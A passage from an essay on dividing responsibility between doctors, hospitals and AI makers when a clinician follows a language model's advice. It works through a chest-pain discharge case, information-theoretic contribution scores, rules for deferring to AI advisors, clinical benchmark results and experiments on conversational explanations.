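Bleher and Braun acknowledge that diffused responsibility can lead to inaction in a hospital, as it does in the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency does less because others are present. But they disagree with writers who think that AI creates an unavoidable "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody had enough control to be responsible. They think a gap appears when people manage diffused responsibility badly. To manage it well, they recommend building in ways to monitor and control the system, involving patients and clinicians in its design, and setting up procedures for errors, including a way for injured patients to complain and be heard.

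These measures are sensible, but they leave open who owes what to the man with the heart attack. Bleher and Braun accept that their account can't determine what share of responsibility each party should receive. Smith and colleagues come closer by proposing that makers, clinicians and hospitals agree to share responsibility before anyone uses a system. Independent clinicians would examine the system and test it in trials with published results. The company would accept responsibility as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to trace a bad recommendation to one programmer. The parties would also agree on criteria for judging how much each contributed to an accident, and could pool the risk through insurance so that the patient gets paid while they resolve any dispute.

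The objection loses much of its force if the agreement names particular duties instead of percentages. Compensation is a fixed sum, so if the hospital pays more of it, the maker pays less. Blame doesn't work that way, because two people who each fail in a duty can both be fully to blame for their own failure. An agreement for the chest-pain case might have included duties like these, which are invented for illustration:

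| Party | Duty agreed before use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Design the model to ask exactly when the pain began before relying on a troponin result | The model relied on the doctor's rough description |
| Hospital | Connect the model to the nurses' notes, or warn doctors that it can't read them | The model had only what the doctor typed |
| Doctor | Read the nurses' notes before discharging a patient with chest pain | She didn't read them |

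With such a list, the doctor's failure to read the notes wouldn't excuse the maker's design, or vice versa. The patient would know what to ask each of them. This also preserves much of the appeal of holding the doctor accountable, since she would still have to explain the discharge, though not why the model's questions never covered the time.

But the parties can only list failures they have thought of, and a conversation can go wrong in more ways than a form with a few boxes. Smith and colleagues would have the parties examine each incident afterwards, but if nobody foresaw the failure, this gives each party another chance to blame the others. An agreement therefore also needs to name one party that will investigate the incident and compensate the patient when no listed duty covers the case. The hospital is probably the best choice because it selected the model, set the doctor's workload,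 and can negotiate with the maker in a way a patient can't. The patient also already knows how to contact it.

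## The view that responsibility should match what the person contributed

A list of duties can show that the doctor, the hospital and the maker each failed at something, but not how much the doctor contributed to the discharge. On the view that responsibility should match contribution, she answers for the decision to the extent that her own judgement determined it. If she passed on a recommendation that she had no means of improving, she answers for little, even if she signed the form. This view appeals to anyone who worries that clinicians take the blame for machines they don't control, but it requires some way to measure a contribution.

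The most developed attempt to measure a person's contribution comes from Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University. They measure only causal responsibility. They note that psychologists treat it as a condition for blame and that courts use it to divide fault, but they don't claim that it equals blame. People who think responsibility should match contribution have to defend that further step themselves.

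### Measuring a contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A yes/no decision that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it always goes the same way, its entropy is 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If a doctor always follows her software's advice, anyone who knows the advice can predict her decision, so the conditional entropy of her decision given the advice is 0.

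The ResQu score is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the system's part is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the facts the system collected, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. When a system gives a yes/no classification Y and a person then makes the decision X, the formula reduces to:

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

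Here H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the advice and the decision. A score of 1 means the person's decisions are unrelated to the advice, and 0 means the advice completely determines them.

Suppose the software recommends discharge for half of all patients, and the doctor departs from its advice at random in 20% of cases, whatever it recommends. Her decisions are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the advice is known is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, which gives her a score of about 0.72. If she departs in 5% of cases she scores 0.29, and in 1% of cases 0.08. Each score is higher than the share of decisions she changed, because a rare departure is hard to predict and so adds more to the score than its frequency.

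Douer and Meyer also calculate what the score should be for an ideal user, who knows how accurate the system is, wants the results it is designed to produce and combines its advice perfectly with her own evidence. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Their main example is a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the decision to an operator. The operator's score drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. They conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because that person may have full authority and still make almost no difference.

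### What people actually contribute, and what they feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether real people behave like the ideal user by asking 60 students to play a factory inspector. Each student saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed a classification system's output. For half the students, the heights of the two kinds of rectangle overlapped heavily, which made these students poor at telling them apart. Every student worked with both a poor system and a good one, and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

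| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

A second experiment gave two good systems to 30 students who were poor judges. One system weighed the two kinds of error as the students did, and the result was much as before: the students' predicted share was 12% and their measured share was 43%. The other favored catching defects so strongly that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The students sensibly relied on it less, and their measured share rose to 85%, against a prediction of 73%.

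Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the average predicted and measured shares, and 0.943 between measured and felt responsibility. These correlations are high, but they show only that the numbers rise and fall together, not that they are close. Poor judges with a good system contributed more than three times what the model predicted. They contributed too much because they overrated their own eyesight, and they did worse than the system would have done alone.

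The students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If doctors are similar, a model that merely sounds expert could make them feel less responsible. This is a guess, though, because the participants were mostly engineering students who learned after every rectangle whether they had been right, and doctors seldom get such feedback after each decision.

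### Judging a single past decision

An average over many decisions can't settle who is responsible for one heart attack. Douer and Meyer therefore add measures of responsibility for past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether ignoring a warning that proves correct always justifies a resignation.

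If the person used the system repeatedly, an investigator can apply the ResQu formula to the records. For a single event, Douer and Meyer propose two separate calculations. One estimates the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three probability estimates: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own evidence alone, and one that combines them correctly. With D as the distance between two estimates (the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap), the share is:

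D(combined, system alone) / [D(combined, system alone) + D(combined, person alone)]

The other calculation measures how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. It divides e^U for the chosen action by e^U for the best available action, so the best action scores 1. U is an action's expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

In their worked example, a system flags a case as a true signal. The system's evidence alone gives a 72% probability of a signal, but the person has seen something that puts it at 1%. Combined correctly, the evidence gives 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person supplied 79% of the information. She rejects the warning, and the case turns out to be a signal. Her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness, because at 8% rejecting the warning was clearly the better choice. She therefore did nothing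 wrong, even though she contributed most of the judgement and the result was bad.

This separation of contribution from fault is the most useful part of the work. The reasonableness score is fragile because it depends on the scale of the payoffs. An action that is 0.25 units of utility worse than the best one scores 0.78. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nobody's preferences but lowers that action's score to 0.08.

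A more serious problem in the chest-pain case is that both calculations start from the information the doctor had when she decided. If she believed the pain had begun in the afternoon, discharge may well count as reasonable. Her mistake was to decide without opening the nurse's notes. An investigator would have to score that earlier choice separately, by weighing the minute it would take to read the notes against the chance that they would change her decision.

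### Would she have made the same mistake alone?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what would have happened without the AI. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, and change one equation while keeping the rest to see what would have followed. On their account, an organisation that introduces an AI system is blameworthy to the extent that the system makes a bad outcome more likely than if people had worked alone. They reduce the blame to account for any time or money saved.

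They study an arrangement in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. An error is avoidable if the person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable if she would have. They assign responsibility as follows:

- For an avoidable error, the AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases are responsible.
- For an inevitable error in a case the AI referred, the person who decided it is responsible.
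- For an inevitable error in a case the AI kept, the AI and the designer are responsible, because the AI should have asked for help even though the help would have failed.

In a test on chest X-rays for pneumonia, the system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and it had referred only 2 of those 85 to the person. The person was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and the AI and the designer for the rest. A stronger image-recognition program played the part of the doctor, so the counts illustrate the method but provide little evidence about hospitals.

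"Inevitable" is also misleading, because it means that this person would have made the same error unaided, and that error could still be grossly careless. In the chest-pain case the model never decides anything, so every patient is like a referred one. If the doctor would have discharged the man anyway, the error counts as inevitable and hers. If she would have kept him in but the model reassured her, the error counts as avoidable and falls to the AI and its designers, even though she didn't read the notes. An inquiry should want to know whether the advice made her decision worse, and the comparison shows that, but it doesn't show whether she took proper care.

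### A small contribution can be the fault

Two hypothetical doctors use the same software. One examines every patient, forms her own opinion and agrees with the software 99 times out of 100, because it is usually right. The other ignores her patients and overrides the software on a whim in a fifth of cases. If the software recommends each option equally often, and the doctors' departures are unrelated to which option it recommends, the careful doctor scores 0.08 and the reckless one 0.72. A doctor who always did the opposite of the advice would score 0, because her decisions would be perfectly predictable from it.

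Douer and Meyer could reply that the score correctly measures causal contribution, because most patients would have had the same treatment without the careful doctor. That is true, but it doesn't justify assigning blame by the score. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) discusses a scientist who reviews a paper with AI help. Ye thinks the reviewer can own a criticism written by a model if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. A record of who wrote what is evidence of whether she took responsibility for the criticism, but it isn't enough to establish this. In the same way, the careful doctor owns the 99 judgements on which she agreed.

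Making no difference to an outcome doesn't always excuse someone. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes two assassins whose bullets hit the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved him by not shooting, yet both are plainly responsible. On Beckers's account, a person is responsible if her act caused the outcome and she believed she could have made the outcome less likely, or could have made herself less likely to cause it without making the outcome more likely. Similarly, a manager who signs an unfair dismissal can't excuse herself by showing that her deputy would have signed it if she hadn't.

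*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test of what someone could have done. Under this test, a person is responsible for an outcome if she had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. The doctor could always have kept the man in the hospital, so she is responsible for the discharge even if her ResQu score is 0. She isn't responsible for the heart attack by the same test, because nothing she could do was certain to prevent it.

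The view gives its worst result for a doctor who discharges everyone the software rates as low risk without reading a note. She contributes nothing and so would carry no responsibility, but her failure to contribute is exactly what her patients would complain about. Scoring people's contributions would also encourage them to do less if low scores were rewarded, or to override the software needlessly if high scores were. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the general question of how agents should act once they know how responsibility will be divided.

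The view is more defensible if it compares what a person contributed with what they had the duty and the means to contribute. Douer and Meyer's ideal user is a rough benchmark. If a good judge with a good system should contribute 47% and a doctor contributes 2%, the doctor should explain the gap. If the ideal share is 12%, a low score is not evidence of neglect. And if a whole department scores near zero because nobody has time to examine patients, the scores count against the hospital that claims its doctors supervise the software.

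### Why conversation breaks the calculation

In the yes/no version of ResQu, the system classifies each case independently, and the person then sees the result. Any part of the person's decision that the advice explains can therefore be credited to the system. In the chest-pain conversation, however, the doctor's own words and questions helped produce the advice.

The general formula does allow information to pass from the person to the system, so an analyst could still calculate a score. But anything the person contributed by influencing the advice would count as the system's part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor leans towards discharge in half her cases and phrases her questions accordingly. The model endorses her leaning 90% of the time, whichever way she leans, and she always follows its final recommendation. Her ResQu score is 0, but it would be absurd to say that she contributed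 nothing, because knowing only her leaning before each conversation would let someone predict her decision 90% of the time, which removes 53% of the uncertainty about it.

The measure can also overstate the doctor's contribution. If the analyst records only the model's final recommendation, any effect of its reassuring tone or choice of emphasis will look like the doctor's independent judgement. Using the whole transcript instead doesn't help, because practically every transcript is unique. Each one appears in the data with exactly one decision, so the decision can be predicted perfectly from the transcript, and every doctor scores 0.

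ResQu also assumes stable probabilities, whereas a doctor's opinion can change between her second and fourth messages. Douer and Meyer acknowledge these limits. In their 2019 experiments paper, they say it is "particularly difficult" to determine the human share when a system takes the initiative in an exchange that resembles a conversation. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an application of ResQu, leaves more complex types of interaction to future work.

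### What a measure for dialogue would need

The doctor would have to record an answer before the exchange. Experiments already do this. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), for example, compares the amounts each participant chose to donate before and after talking to a human or an AI advisor. A doctor should give a probability as well as a decision, because the decision could remain "keep him in" even if the doctor became much less confident in it.

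An investigator would also need to know what the model advises when someone asks a neutral question, such as "What should happen next for this patient?" Because a language model's answers vary, this means asking the same version many times. It also means varying the facts and the wording separately. Here is how the chest-pain case might look, with invented estimates of the man's risk:

| Estimate | Risk of a heart attack |
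|---|---|
| Doctor, before the conversation | 10% |
| Model, neutral question with the nurse's notes | 12% |
| Model, neutral question with the facts the doctor typed | 3% |
| Model, at the end of the actual conversation | 2% |
| Doctor, after the conversation | 2% |

The doctor's estimate fell from 10% to 2%, probably because the model's low estimate reassured her. But the model's estimate was low mainly because she gave it misleading facts. Her phrasing and later messages made little difference. A single percentage for her share would conceal this, so a useful measure would report her effect on the model and its effect on her separately.

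Tracing influence from message to message could give a more detailed picture of who contributed what. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool that breaks a joint task into specific requirements and identifies who stated each one and what prompted it. An AI can influence a requirement indirectly, such as by asking a question that makes the user think of it. In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI supplied 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, and a larger share of the small details. When ten users saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Douer and Meyer's students had judged their contributions well, but they worked with a red or green light and received constant feedback. People may be much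 worse at it after a long conversation. However, ten users is a small sample, and some may have changed their ratings because they trusted the tool.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) proposes a more general measure, which compares how well a language model predicts one speaker's words with and without the other speaker's earlier messages. The paper lists clinical dialogue as a possible use. But the measure tracks influence on words, which can differ from influence on a decision. A doctor who repeats an AI advisor's argument in order to reject it would appear heavily influenced.

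All of these tools still need the doctor's first answer, which is also the hardest thing to get in a busy emergency department. Writing it down takes time and may make her more careful or more stubborn. A hospital could ask for it in a random sample of cases, which would show how its doctors usually respond to the model. But for a patient outside the sample, an inquiry would have to reconstruct the doctor's first opinion from a transcript that begins with her question.

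## When it is reasonable to defer to the advisor

Even a complete record of how much the model influenced the doctor would not show whether she was right to follow it. People often follow better-informed advisors, and we don't usually blame a patient for taking tablets that a pharmacist recommended. If the doctor was entitled to defer to the model in the same way, its mistake may excuse hers, but otherwise she was wrong to defer to it.

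### Experts and equals

Philosophers treat an expert's word differently from an equal's. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses the philosopher Keren's view that an authority on a question gives a listener a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". A passenger who trusts the pilot's word that a rattling wing is safe doesn't weigh it against her own impression of the wing.

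When two doctors have similar training and the same test results, neither has a reason to disregard her own opinion. On the equal-weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, so a disagreement should make both less confident. They can then compare reasons and may find that one of them missed something.

Some writers treat AI systems as experts. Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who cares only about accuracy should align her verdict with a superior system's, although Bjerring and Busch worry about the effect on patient-centred medicine. Many guidelines instead require that a person be able to overrule the system, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk uses. They seldom specify when a person should do so, and people sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 2015, five people suffered serious injuries on the Smiler rollercoaster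 at Alton Towers after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

Pozzi and colleagues test these policies on an invented patient, a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. The system has compared the patient's data with those of many similar patients. The doctor can see that the patient is stable and has heard how worried the patient is about another bleed. Because they disagree partly about the evidence and partly about which risk matters more, the doctor has no reason to disregard either the system's output or her own impression. She might compromise on a short course of the drug.

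A compromise isn't always safer than the options on either side of it, and an invented case can't show that this one is. But the case exposes a weakness in the argument for deference. An accuracy figure describes how a system performs across many patients, and it is a poor guide to one patient about whom the doctor has information the system lacks. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, doesn't rank such a system as a superior, an inferior or a peer, and instead calls it an "epistemic nudge".

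### A second opinion that can't give reasons

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a practical rule based on second opinions between doctors. A patient or doctor may seek a second opinion, or an institution may require one, as breast cancer screening in Germany does. The second doctor should take as much care as if hers were the first opinion, so Kempt and Nagel treat the two doctors as peers. If they agree, the doctor in charge has no reason to suspect a mistake. If they disagree, the doctor in charge may keep her own diagnosis, but she has to justify it.

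In their view, a diagnostic AI can't simply take the second doctor's place, because it doesn't respond to reasons. The doctor can give it as many as she likes and its output will stay the same, so she is left with an opinion she can't refute or responsibly ignore. If she could adjust the system's settings, she might keep doing so until she got a result she found sensible, and then it would no longer be a check on her.

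Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her own diagnosis and then consults the system. If it agrees, she can go ahead, and if it contradicts her, she must ask another doctor. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that a doctor may be tempted to ask the machine first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest systems that only react to the doctor's diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. The doctor in the chest-pain case asked whether the man could go home before she had settled on an answer, so there was no diagnosis for the model to contradict.

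Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor consults a colleague with an excellent record, who disagrees with her and then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They think she couldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This seems partly right. The colleague can't answer to the patient, but the death doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct, and it would be foolish to ignore it.

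The rule has practical problems too. Asking another doctor takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the other doctor may recommend a third treatment. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue for a symmetrical burden of proof, so that a doctor would have to justify agreeing with the system as well as disagreeing with it. The doctor and the system could agree for different reasons and both be wrong.

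Kempt and Nagel wrote about systems that produce a diagnosis but can't discuss it. A language model gives reasons, responds to objections and sometimes concedes, much as a peer would. Whether this makes it more reasonable to defer to the model depends on how good its reasons are.

### What an argument is worth

Suppose a doctor and an AI advisor each judge the same 1,000 yes/no cases, such as whether a patient can go home. She is right in 80% of them and the advisor in 90%, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. (All these numbers are invented.) Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. Only the advisor is right in 180, and only the doctor in 80. When they disagree, the probability that the advisor is right is therefore:

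(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

That probability is a good reason to lean towards the advisor, but it is well below the 90% that the advisor's record suggests. If she always deferred, she would replace a right answer with a wrong one in nearly a third of their disagreements.

Now she asks the advisor to justify its answer. The odds that the answer is right start at 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often she would get such a defence from a right advisor divided by how often she would get it from a wrong one. Language models sometimes argue well for wrong answers. If this advisor defends wrong answers as fluently as right ones, the ratio is 1 and the probability that it is right stays at 0.69. The defence may make her feel surer, but it gives her no more reason to defer.

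A fact that she can check is more useful. Suppose the advisor gives her one, such as when the pain began, and such facts turn out to be true in 80% of the cases where its answer is right and 20% of the cases where its answer is wrong. The likelihood ratio that the answer is right is then 4 if the fact is true and ¼ if it is false.

| Cases out of 1,000 | Advisor right | Doctor right | Probability that the advisor is right |
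|---|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| Disagreements where the fact holds up | 144 | 16 | 0.90 |
| Disagreements where the fact fails | 36 | 64 | 0.36 |

If she follows the advisor when the fact holds up and her own judgement when it doesn't, she gets 928 cases right, compared with 900 if she always defers and 800 if she never does.

A conversation can therefore support her decision only through what she can check outside it, including against her own knowledge. If the model mentions a diagnosis she hadn't thought of, she can recognise that it fits what she saw at the bedside. But the check must be one that a wrong answer would probably fail. In the chest-pain case, the model relied on a normal troponin. The laboratory report would have confirmed that result, but this would have meant little so soon after the pain began, so the useful check was the nurse's note of the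 time.

The doctor doesn't need to know whether the model's stated reason produced its answer. A fact the model cites is evidence for the answer if it is more likely to hold up when the answer is right than when it is wrong, however the model came to mention it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested mostly small or older models, found that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs that a model's stated clinical reasoning produced its answer. It recommends that humans oversee the medical concepts a model cites.

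The same arithmetic supports Kempt and Nagel when the doctor and the advisor disagree. Suppose the doctor takes each disagreement to a colleague who is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. The advisor is then right with probability 0.90 if the colleague agrees with the advisor and 0.36 if the colleague agrees with the doctor. The colleague's opinion is exactly as useful as the checkable fact, but the colleague would have to look at the 260 patients in every thousand on whom the doctor and the advisor disagree.

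Their rule does worse when the doctor and the advisor agree. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But a doctor who types in the facts passes her mistakes on to the model. If both were wrong in 80 cases instead of 20, while each was as accurate as before, 9.3% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. An agreed answer would then be hardly more reliable than the advisor's answer alone.

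### How accurate the advisors are now

An AI advisor can now plausibly be right 90% of the time. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models by having them question simulated patients in 333 cases written by clinicians. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 87.4%. To pass a case, a model also had to ask about every essential topic and carry out every required step, such as ordering a test. The best model, Opus 5, passed only 29.4% of cases. A right diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the model looked for facts that could have proved it wrong.

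Accuracy on a written summary may not carry over to a conversation. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better when it questioned the patient than when it read a summary, but DeepSeek-v4-pro did 34.5 points worse.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly missed cases or false alarms. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, gave 20 models summaries of 900 synthetic patients and scored whether they flagged those who needed more than routine care. The five best models missed about 2% to 2.5% of the serious cases and raised false alarms in 27% to 29% of the benign ones.

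Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and that a model misses 2% of them and raises a false alarm for 28% of the other 900. It would flag 350 patients, 252 of them needlessly. It would class the remaining 650 as routine and be wrong about only 2. The model classifies about 75% of all patients correctly, but 99.7% of its routine classifications are right, compared with only 28% of its alarms.

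On these figures, a doctor could reasonably defer to a model that told her not to worry. However, the test treated each summary as accurate, and Cortico Health Technologies left out cases that a summary couldn't settle. Those cases were harder, and in an audit 27.0% of the models' answers to them were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. These percentages are rough because AI reviewers did much of the judging. The case of the man with chest pain would also have been hard, but because his summary was wrong.

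*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful advice more directly, using cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists at Stanford. A doctor who simply applied the advice would have risked severe harm to the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates. The tests predate the GPT-6 generation, so the rates are probably lower now.

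Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A doctor who only checks facts can miss these errors, because everything in the advice can be true while the most important step is missing. To notice an omission, she needs a guideline or her own idea of what the advice should contain.

Some tests suggest that models' written advice is now better than doctors'. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. On a benchmark OpenAI designed to be difficult, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also reports that the rate of health responses with a flagged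 factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the rate itself.

Pozzi and colleagues partly dismiss the case for deference on the ground that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. These results weaken that objection, although they are a company's results for its own products. They don't affect Pozzi and colleagues' point about what the doctor can see and the system can't.

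Managers have much less evidence of whether an advisor is reliable. A manager who asks a chatbot whom to promote never finds out how the other candidate would have done, so it's hard even to say what 90% accuracy would mean.

### If she has to check everything, why ask?

Checking every answer brings back the dilemma Habli and colleagues described, because the advisor then saves the doctor little work. Wu and colleagues argue that people can't keep reviewing AI advice case by case as its volume grows. On Keren's account, deferring to an authority means relying on it instead of gathering more evidence, so a doctor who checks everything isn't deferring.

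Durán and Jongsma, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, suggest checking the system instead of each answer. If there are good indicators that the system is reliable, a doctor can be justified in believing its output even if nobody can see how it works. This is still a check outside the conversation, but a hospital or regulator can do much of it once for every doctor. It justifies trust in cases like those tested, but it can't detect that a doctor has typed in the wrong time.

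She also doesn't need to check every answer. In the worked example, checking the 260 disagreements prevents 28 errors compared with always deferring, or about one error for every nine checks. Checking the 740 agreements would find 160 in which the fact fails, but the agreed answer would still be right in 144 of those, so a doctor who only wanted to be right as often as possible would never change her mind because of such a check.

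Some mistakes are much worse than others. If a doctor and an AI advisor agree to send a man with chest pain home, a 10% chance that they're wrong is far too high, and a second blood test is a small burden by comparison. It makes sense to check first where wrong advice could do serious harm, starting with the facts the doctor supplied from memory.

A randomised study by Wu and colleagues does not support the idea that asking an AI advisor more questions makes it safer to defer to. Physicians who used the chat assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages was unrelated to the quality of their plans. Doctors may have asked more about harder cases, which could hide some benefit.

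### What deference excuses

Kempt and Nagel consider the argument that a system's accuracy reduces the doctor's responsibility. If a certified system is at least as accurate as a doctor, someone who makes an error by following it had good reason to trust it and seems somewhat less responsible for the result. Society already accepts something similar with medicines, which doctors prescribe knowing that some patients will have serious side effects. Kempt and Nagel reply that the doctor must still make a diagnosis herself, because otherwise nobody could be responsible for a mistake.

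That is a reason to require a diagnosis from her, as is the patient's need for one person who can explain the decision, but neither is a reason to blame her. If she follows the advisor when it has a 0.90 chance of being right, and it turns out to be wrong, she still made the better choice. Overriding it would have been more likely to harm the patient and might have exposed her to legal risk. She owes the patient an explanation, and she can say that the advisor is usually right about such cases and that the fact it relied on held up when she checked.

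The doctor in the chest-pain case can't say this. She may have had good reason to trust the model about patients whose pain had begun several hours before the blood test, but her patient wasn't one of them, and she could have found that out. If the nurse had also written down the wrong time, the doctor could have checked the notes, found that they supported the model, and made the same mistake, but she would have had a good excuse.

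## Conversation compared with a single output in experiments

If being able to question the model made the doctor in the chest-pain case a better judge of its advice, her mistake is harder to excuse. Experiments can test whether conversation has this effect by giving people the same advice either in a conversation or as a single output, as long as some of the advice is wrong. Measuring how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice is more useful than counting right decisions, because someone who follows every recommendation will do well whenever the advisor is good.

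Many of these experiments come from research on explainable AI, in which one program makes a recommendation and a chatbot explains it. In the chest-pain case, the same model did both. Most participants in the experiments were members of the public, so trials with physicians are a better guide to what doctors do.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju gave 306 people ten loan applications each. Participants read 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their decisions. The system was right about seven of the ten applicants.

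The experiment had five groups. One saw only the recommendation. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts had counted most and the smallest change that would have reversed the recommendation. Three groups got the same explanations through a chat. In the first version, people chose questions from buttons and menus. The second version also steered them back to the three facts behind their original decision. In the third, they could type anything to a chatbot running on GPT-4.

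| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the system's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Chat with buttons and steering | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

People who saw explanations were much more likely to give up a right answer when the system contradicted it. The dashboard alone halved the rate at which people kept a right answer, so most of the drop came from having explanations in any form. The two chats with buttons were not significantly worse than the dashboard, but the GPT-4 chatbot was. Only the plain chat with buttons clearly made people more willing to accept the system's corrections. The differences in final accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

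In their tests, He and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood the system. People who received explanations rated the system as more understandable and predictable than those who didn't, but the chats had no clear advantage over the dashboard, and other measures of trust didn't change. These results barely support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

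The percentages for keeping a right answer are rough, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. Even so, the results don't support the idea that being able to ask questions helps people resist bad advice.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations produced an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Many people feel they know how a zip works until they have to describe it step by step. Similarly, someone who reads that a low income counted against an applicant may feel that she knows how the system decides, although she couldn't predict its next recommendation. A fluent chatbot could strengthen this feeling by answering every question.

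Some of the results fit this account. People who felt they understood the system better tended to over-rely on it more, and the GPT-4 group did worst on a test of whether they knew which facts mattered to the system. But the test was indirect, because it compared the facts that participants said had influenced their own decisions with the facts that had most influenced the system. Anyone who understood the system and disagreed with it would have scored badly. Having people explain how the system worked and then rate their understanding again would have been a more direct test. The GPT-4 group also spent over an hour on the study, so some of them may have stopped arguing because they were tired.

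Fixed explanations can also make people more likely to follow an AI system's advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

### Chatbots that explain and chatbots that ask

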